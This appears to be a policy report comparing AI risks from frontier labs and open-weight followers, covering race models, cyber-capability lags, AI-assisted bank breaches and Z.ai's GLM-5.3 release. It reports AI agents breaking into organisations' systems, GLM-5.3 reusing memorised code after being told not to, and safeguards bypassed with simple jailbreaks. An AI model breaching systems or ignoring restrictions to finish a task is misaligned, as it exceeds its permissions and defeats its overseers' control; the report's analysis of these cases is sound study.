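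## Whether danger is greatest at the frontier or among close followers

Distillation worries American officials mainly because it helps Chinese companies catch up. But people disagree about whether companies that are catching up are more dangerous than those in front. Those who fear that AI systems will escape human control usually focus on the leading laboratories, while those who fear criminals and hostile states focus on the developers a few months behind, especially the ones that publish their weights.

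### The two arguments

The argument that the frontier is more dangerous runs as follows:

1. New dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models.
2. A company trains, tests and uses its strongest models internally before outsiders can examine them.
3. If such a model acts against its developer's wishes, its greater ability makes it harder to notice and stop.
4. So the risk of losing control of AI is greatest inside the leading companies.

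The first premise is well supported for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that closed models have consistently been the most capable since testing began in 2023. Two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in April 2026.

The argument about close followers starts from the people who might misuse a model:

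1. Few criminals could build a frontier model, and the companies that sell access to one can watch for misuse.
2. Close followers reach the same abilities within months, and many of them charge less or publish their weights.
3. Once the weights are public, nobody can monitor every user, keep the safeguards in place or withdraw the model.
4. So the number of people who can misuse an ability grows most when a follower releases it.

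A company can completely withdraw a closed model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Close followers' models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, and the two models got equally far. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far, but each attempt cost $1.19.

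These arguments concern different harms, so both can be right. Loss of control could begin with a model that only its developer can use, if it broke out of a test. Deliberate misuse depends on how many people have access to a model and what they want to do with it, so a published model could help thousands of fraudsters even if it were too weak to escape anything. Judging which danger is greater overall would require comparing how likely and how severe each one is, and there are no good measurements of likelihood or severity for either.

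Neither argument is based on nationality. The follower argument applies fully to an American company that publishes a powerful model, and less to a Chinese company that keeps its model closed and monitors its customers.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes objects that restricting open weights misses part of the problem. Many companies let customers train closed models further, and in one experiment researchers undid a closed OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes also argues that restrictions would push users towards informal channels and providers that nobody oversees. The objection weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. A company that offers further training can inspect the examples, refuse the customer or delete the altered model, none of which is possible once it has published the weights.

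### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal model of the frontier problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

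A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

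where Δ is the leader's margin over the team in second place. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.6. A's lead is 0.3, so A chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. B could overtake A only by setting its own safety just below 0.2, which would give B an expected payoff of just under 0.2. B expects 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 if it lets A win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if A raised its safety to 0.6, B could win with a safety level just below 0.3. B would then expect almost 0.3 from winning and only 0.24 from letting A win, so it would cut its safety and overtake A. The risk of being overtaken this way keeps A from choosing a safety level above 0.5.

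If A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to about 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83%. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.3, A can choose complete safety.

The formula supports Amodei's claim that a lead buys time for caution. It also places the disaster at the frontier, because A wins the race and A's system fails, though B contributes by being close behind. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. In the model, a leading American company's dread of a Chinese victory makes it less careful, even if it has good reasons for that dread.

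Additional teams also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about the teams' capabilities does too, according to *Racing to the precipice*. Take two teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its competitor's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Published estimates of who is ahead could therefore increase the danger, though governments also need them to prepare.

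The model leaves out most of what makes open-weight followers worrying. Capabilities are fixed at the start, so B cannot distil A's AI model or learn from its published research. If B could, A's progress would also help B, and running faster would widen A's lead less than it expected. The race also ends when one team wins, and the formula does not include misuse by outsiders. In reality, a company that comes second can still publish its weights, and people outside the race can use them to do harm.

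Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two competitors learn over time and partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up with the leader or overtake it. Each can also build a weaker version of the technology that it understands better. *IAEA Solution* (2022) examines deals in which a leader shares some technology in return for restraint. These deals can work in some cases where paying the laggard to hold back would fail, though sometimes only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too small nor too large.

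### Marginal risk and the time to adapt

The follower argument depends on what a release adds to existing dangers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess this marginal risk. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then describes the risk without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then shows what the open model adds and how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse.

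An open model may add little to the risk of email fraud, because criminals can already write convincing emails with a closed chatbot and the same spam filters apply whichever model they use. An open model that could turn newly discovered software flaws into working attacks would add much more risk if criminals had no other way to get that help.

Whether frontier developers or close followers pose the greater danger depends partly on how well the leading companies protect their own models. A weaker open model gives criminals little that is new if they can easily jailbreak the strongest closed models, but if those models are well protected, the first open model of similar ability adds a lot. Better safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI therefore increase the marginal risk of a follower's release, although they reduce the total risk.

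Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that governments can't prevent the spread for long, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, and that they should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

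UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability between open-weight models and the best closed models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed ones. Defenders without that access benefit less. Whether the lag is long enough also depends on the threat. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may take months to install the update, and defences against a new pathogen could take far longer.

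Toner's concept makes it harder to blame followers alone, because the time defenders have to prepare for an ability begins when a frontier company creates it and ends when a follower makes it widely available. Defenders would have more time if the follower waited to publish. If the frontier company waited, the ability would appear later and probably spread later too.

### Measurements of the lag

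Testers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one and counting the months between their releases. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, range from two to eight months.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks reported by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
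| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Almost 7 months |

The hacking estimates are UK AISI's. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, which tested V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

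*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

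Most of CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, and both scored 96% in one competition. It was far behind on CAISI's hacking test (32% against 71%) and on a private programming test (44% against 78%), neither of which was in DeepSeek's report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look weak. A buyer who needs help with mathematics could still reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was almost level with the frontier.

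Task length also affects the estimates. UK AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 but stalled after step 11. UK AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may stall either from lacking a hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

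UK AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. Older figures are harder to compare. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of five to 22 months, depending on the task.

#### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI reported how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed in ability rather than in months. On the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. ExploitBench tests whether models can develop working attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, and the strongest American models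 achieved it on an average of 20.

These large gaps can appear even when followers are only a few months behind, because the frontier sometimes jumps, as it did in April 2026. If the usual lag of four to seven months applied to that jump, followers would have reached the new level between August and November. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict that they would, though GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August.

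K3's results are also less certain than those of the other models, because UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on it. The overall hacking score they gave K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

The gap in ability also overstates the gap in what criminals can use. To measure the models' full ability, the testers switched off the American companies' filters, which ordinary customers cannot do.

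A follower can be dangerous without matching the frontier. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of what K3 could do against well-protected targets.

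### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial companies and stole customers' data. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. Far fewer customers were affected at KB Kookmin Bank (119) and Hana Bank (89), according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

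The American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX needs an outside language model, and the attacker's copy mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

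News reports said the attacker had asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. But Claude Code was running other companies' models in some sessions, so one of those models may have answered. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) noted that it was unclear which model was used in the remaining sessions.

The attacker's identity is uncertain too, and none of the evidence below points to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese, based on the choice of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. In one session, the user requested a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Police had not established whether one person or a group was responsible, Lee wrote, and most of the 28 internet addresses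 they had identified hid the attacker's tracks. The authorities had not named or charged anyone by October 8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

The breaches support the claim that AI lets one person attack many targets quickly, which is how CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described the case to reporters. They are weaker evidence that published weights are dangerous. Bot Mutiny reported that CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access. If so, the attacker was using a hosted service, and its operator could have monitored the requests and cut the customer off. The breaches would then reflect a failure of monitoring, which can also happen with closed models.

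It is also unclear how much DeepSeek's model added to the attack. ARTEX also works with ChatGPT and Claude, so the attacker might have carried it out with another model, although stricter safeguards might have made that harder. To measure the marginal risk, investigators would need to test the same attack with the alternatives available at the time.

The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was meant for security testing, stopped releasing it publicly after the attacks. This does not remove the copies people already have. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate spying operation that had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

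### Misuse of closed models and the limits of the record

Criminals and spies have misused closed American models extensively. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes people using Claude to extort money with stolen data, create ransomware for sale and help North Korean workers fraudulently obtain remote jobs. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'* reports that Chinese hackers automated about 80% of a separate attack with Anthropic's model and that, according to the company's head of threat intelligence, they had little to do beyond approving its steps. Closed access allowed Anthropic to discover this serious misuse but didn't prevent it.

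Fortune (2025) reported that suspected members of the North Korean group Kimsuky used ChatGPT in 2025 to forge a South Korean military identity card. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reported that the group was running language models offline by August 2026. The offline use is better evidence for the follower argument than the Korean bank breaches are, because no AI company can monitor a model on Kimsuky's own computers.

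There is also evidence of harm from the frontier. Claims Journal reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026. Neither side of the argument can yet point to a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

Counting known cases would not settle which kind of model people misuse more. Anthropic can search its own records for criminals and publish what it finds, while investigators usually discover misuse of a downloaded model only if the attacker makes a mistake. CrowdStrike could identify the models in the Korean case because the attacker had left chat histories in folders that anyone could open.

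## Chinese companies' safety commitments and the release of GLM-5.3

Several Chinese developers had promised to manage the dangers of their models before DeepSeek's R1 started the dispute. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed an international pledge in May 2024, and 17 companies signed a Chinese pledge that December. The hardest case for such promises came in August 2026, when Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. In one test, the model was nearly as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

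### The pledges of 2024 and what followed

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of an AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, define how much risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model they could not keep below that level. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) notes that China's government did not join the statement that other governments made at the summit. Zhipu missed the February deadline, as did France's Mistral.

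The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with ties to the industry ministry. The companies that signed it, including DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and tell users more about what the models can and can't do. Clark's statement in September 2025 that DeepSeek had made no public commitment to the basics of responsible development was therefore too sweeping. Still, the pledge was vague. It did not require companies to define a level of danger at which they would stop, and a company that broke it faced no penalty.

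In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines that no model should cross, and yellow lines as early warnings, for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. A developer that adopted it would have to decide in advance which test results would stop a release, but adoption is voluntary. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers almost the same dangers, which suggests some influence from this framework or from the Western policies it resembles.

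### Content control and protection against catastrophe

Chinese law is stricter than these pledges but mostly addresses a different problem. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have imposed content rules on companies that offer AI to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

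A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, tells companies how to test their services. They must test the model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also test it on at least 500 harmless questions, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, business misconduct and people's rights. A general clause tells companies to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but none of the 31 risks specifically covers them. A model could therefore pass the test and still help someone plan an attack with a pathogen.

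Parts of the standard would be uncontroversial in the West. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it requires companies to disclose certain information about their models, and they found strong overlap between Chinese and American documents on this kind of transparency.

| Document | Date | Who must follow it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Companies offering AI to the public in China | Content |
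| TC260-003 | February 2024 | The same companies, in practice | Content |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Signatories, voluntarily | Catastrophic risks |
| Chinese industry pledge | December 2024 | Signatories, voluntarily | General safety practice |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework | July 2025 | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it | Catastrophic risks |
| Labelling rules for AI-generated material | September 2025 | Online services in China | Content |
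| DeepSeek's risk policy | December 2026 | DeepSeek, voluntarily | Catastrophic risks |

The binding documents in the table are mainly about content, and those about catastrophic risks are all voluntary. Officials have started to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. Version 2.0 of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks. Neither document requires developers to pass a test before publishing weights. The 2023 rules don't fill this gap because they cover services inside China, not models downloaded abroad.

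China does regulate AI, despite what some foreign critics say. Its registration system doesn't prove that Chinese models are safe, though some defenders cite it as proof. The system does show that Chinese developers can train a model to refuse whole categories of requests when the law requires it.

### Why the companies make these promises

Foreign accusations cannot explain the Interim Measures, TC260-003 or the 2024 pledges, which all came before R1, but they may explain some of the later steps. DeepSeek published its risk policy 13 days after the House committees released their report on Chinese models. A company would probably need longer than that to write such a policy, but the committees had been investigating since April, so DeepSeek had more time to prepare a response.

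Domestic regulation explains the political refusals well. It explains the delay of GLM-5.3 less well, because none of these rules required a delay. Chinese officials could have asked for one privately, but Z.ai attributed it to security assessments and stronger safeguards.

The evidence for commercial motives is better. GLM-5.2 had attracted overseas developers by coming close to the leading American models at a much lower price, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Z.ai was evidently addressing foreigners when it explained its plans for GLM-5.3, because it did so on X, which China blocks, in wording that echoed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. But it also had customers in China to reassure. By mid-September, 100 security firms had built GLM models into their products, and cybersecurity had become the first industry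 to bring Z.ai large-scale revenue, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in 证券时报, a financial newspaper owned by People's Daily.

Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced the delay, KrASIA reported, after rising more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June. The fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Z.ai announced a much stronger model on the same day.

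Some of the concern is probably sincere. Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI that copies itself or deceives regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from China and the United States, collected in April 2024. They left out international declarations to see what each side told its own public. The American and Chinese documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. This makes it unlikely that Chinese developers adopted safety language only to answer American critics, though the documents don't show how carefully companies test.

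These motives are hard to separate in a single decision, because a company would have reason to delay a model like GLM-5.3 whether it worried about hackers or wanted foreign banks to trust it.

### The two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it wrote that the model's abilities would help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai said it would let selected security partners try the model first and release the weights in about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Concordia co-wrote the 2025 framework, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese practice is improving, but a single earlier example would disprove Wagner's claim.

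Z.ai's own test results gave it good reason for caution. On CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find and confirm security flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0%, but GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4%.

This improvement was deliberate. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on cybersecurity tasks in simulated environments, Axios reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that the company had wanted a model better at finding flaws and had not expected its skill at exploiting them to improve so much. But Z.ai could hardly have been surprised that the two skills improved together, since both depend on understanding how software fails.

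The company described three layers of protection: screening requests to its service for abuse, checking the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and training the model to refuse malicious requests. It said that only the last would still work after it published the weights, according to 证券时报. It also acknowledged on X that it could not then control how people modified or used the model.

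Z.ai was less convincing about its "trusted access" programme, which would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.ai cannot enforce that limit on people who download the weights, so it could last only if the company kept those abilities out of the public version. Later tests give little evidence that it did so.

The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion in the full model. Z.ai published Flash's weights while the full model's were still under review, and the licence lets anyone use and change Flash. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, the delay protected the public less than it seemed to.

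#### The case for publishing

Z.ai argued that a few companies with closed models should not control the best defensive tools, and that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need them too. As evidence, Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

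Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's model, after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel had tested GLM-5.3, and the company's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model's low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work".

These benefits are real, but most did not depend on publishing the weights in August. Z.ai could have scanned open-source projects with a model on its own servers. Publication matters most to defenders who cannot send confidential code to an outside company or who, like Hugging Face, find that a provider's safeguards block legitimate work.

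### Brockman's warning

Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of August seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web pointed out in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

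This was a forecast about attackers, not a judgement of how carefully Z.ai had tested its model. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had limited its models' hacking abilities to trusted defenders since earlier in the year, and that other companies had since released the weights of models only a few months behind. He advised organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI sells AI that can do this, and GLM-5.3 competes with it at a lower price.

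Brockman's forecast also came only weeks after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems. That doesn't make him wrong about GLM-5.3, and he used the break-in as his main example of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. Nathan Lambert, who works for neither OpenAI nor Z.ai, saw a similar danger. He called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", which puts less blame on Z.ai because it implies that these capabilities would have spread without the company.

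### Tests of the published model

CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems. GLM-5.3 also ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag.

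Anthropic's own analysis followed on September 29. GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release when it introduced the model in April. But by September Anthropic's best model was Mythos 5, which is clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own figures.

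Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports tougher restrictions on Chinese AI, so it matters that others reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave GLM-5.3 an average of 8.34 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. Z.ai had described its model's hacking ability fairly accurately. Its own result was equivalent to about 8.70 points, and CAISI's was about 9.8, although CAISI counted the best of three tries.

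GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test. Kimi K3 had not done so on any of them in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited K3's reassuring result as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat, but the result did not hold for GLM-5.3, the next leading Chinese model. Attempting all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 would cost about $680 at normal prices, which many criminals could afford.

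The Japanese institute warned against reading too much into these scores. The test used part of a browser without its usual surrounding protections, and it involved known flaws, which the model might have seen in training. The Israeli-founded security firm Irregular found evidence of such memorisation in a different test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code helped GLM-5.3 find flaws in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Memorisation can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results, however, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown browser flaws and tested the resulting attack in an isolated environment.

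In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated network attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks were not identical. The American lead looks considerably larger on these longer tasks than on ExploitBench.

#### Weak safeguards in the public version

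In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and that the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", but acknowledged that its abilities could also help defenders.

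Comparing downloaded weights with a protected service is only partly fair to the developer, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. But a bypass rate of at least 64% means that the model's own refusals were weak, and Z.ai had said it would use the two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's 13 attack tasks, which supports Anthropic's result, although security professionals have legitimate uses for some of that help.

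Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. An agent that ignores one restriction to finish a task may ignore others, which is a risk for a company that gives the model access to its systems. Z.ai did not immediately comment when asked about the findings. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Chinese AI needed more safety testing and expected the leading laboratories to make corrections.

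### Whether the delay was meaningful caution

Z.ai delayed a release that it could not reverse, warned the public about the danger and gave outside security firms early access. It was therefore not reckless in the sense of releasing a model without checking its risks.

The delay's main weakness was that Z.ai announced the publication date along with the review. A review can protect the public only if some result would stop or postpone the release, and a company that has promised to publish weights in two weeks will find it hard to withhold them. The Seoul commitments were meant to solve this problem by having companies define intolerable risk in advance. Z.ai published the weights in August as planned, and a month later Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Either the review missed a weakness that was easy to find, or Z.ai knew about it and published anyway.

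Two weeks is also very little time for such work. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points, compared with its final 8.34, because of problems with the test settings. A company in a hurry could make a similar mistake and conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. Z.ai did not underestimate the model's ability in this way, but safeguards are at least as easy to misjudge.

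The two-week head start helped defenders somewhat, since a flaw that software maintainers fix stays fixed after criminals get the model. But it helped much less than Project Glasswing did. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before models of similar ability became widely available, about four and a half months after its announcement. Many users also need more than two weeks to install fixes.

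The accusation against Z.ai is stronger than the one Amodei made against DeepSeek in 2025, because DeepSeek's R1 was too weak to add much danger, while GLM-5.3 clearly outperformed earlier open-weight models at writing working attacks. Z.ai knew this because it had published the scores. Whether the release was irresponsible depends on whether the benefits to defenders outweighed the added danger, and nobody has measured either well. The known harm is still limited. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches used GLM-5.3 in some sessions but relied mainly on a DeepSeek model.

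### What might have satisfied the critics

The easiest improvement would have been for Z.ai to make publication depend on a test result instead of a date. For example, it could have announced that it would publish the weights only after outside testers had failed to bypass the model's refusals with common jailbreaks. Government testers were available in principle, since UK AISI and CAISI had examined Kimi K3 before its planned publication. This condition would have answered much of Anthropic's criticism and fitted Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, but it would not have stopped a skilled person from training the refusals away afterwards.

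Z.ai could have dealt with that risk by publishing a version without the extra cybersecurity training and keeping the stronger one on its servers. People could try to add the training themselves, but they would need suitable practice environments and a lot of computing power. Z.ai could then also have enforced the "trusted access" programme. However, the public version might still have been dangerous, because general programming skill also helps with hacking. Defenders who can't use an outside service would also have had a weaker tool.

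OpenAI and Anthropic took a third course with their most capable hacking models, requiring organisations to register to use them. If Z.ai had done the same, it would have met Brockman's and Anthropic's main objection but given up the openness that distinguishes it from both companies. Foreign customers would have had to send their code to Z.ai or a partner, and if the servers were in China, this would have revived the complaint about user data that critics had made against DeepSeek's app.

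No safety measure could have satisfied the critics who object to Z.ai because it is Chinese. Z.ai can address objections to GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the critics who raise them would have a more credible case if they stated what bypass rate they would accept in an open-weight model and applied the same limit to American ones.

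## How safety failures at leading Western companies are judged

Anyone who wants Z.ai to meet a fixed limit on how often its safeguards are bypassed should want OpenAI and Anthropic to meet it too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic weakened a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. Readers can use these cases to compare how critics and governments treat American and Chinese companies.

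### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine American, Chinese and European developers on the same 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people. The experts graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the areas.

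The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the six areas. An A+ would be worth 4.3 points.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D | Yes |
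| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

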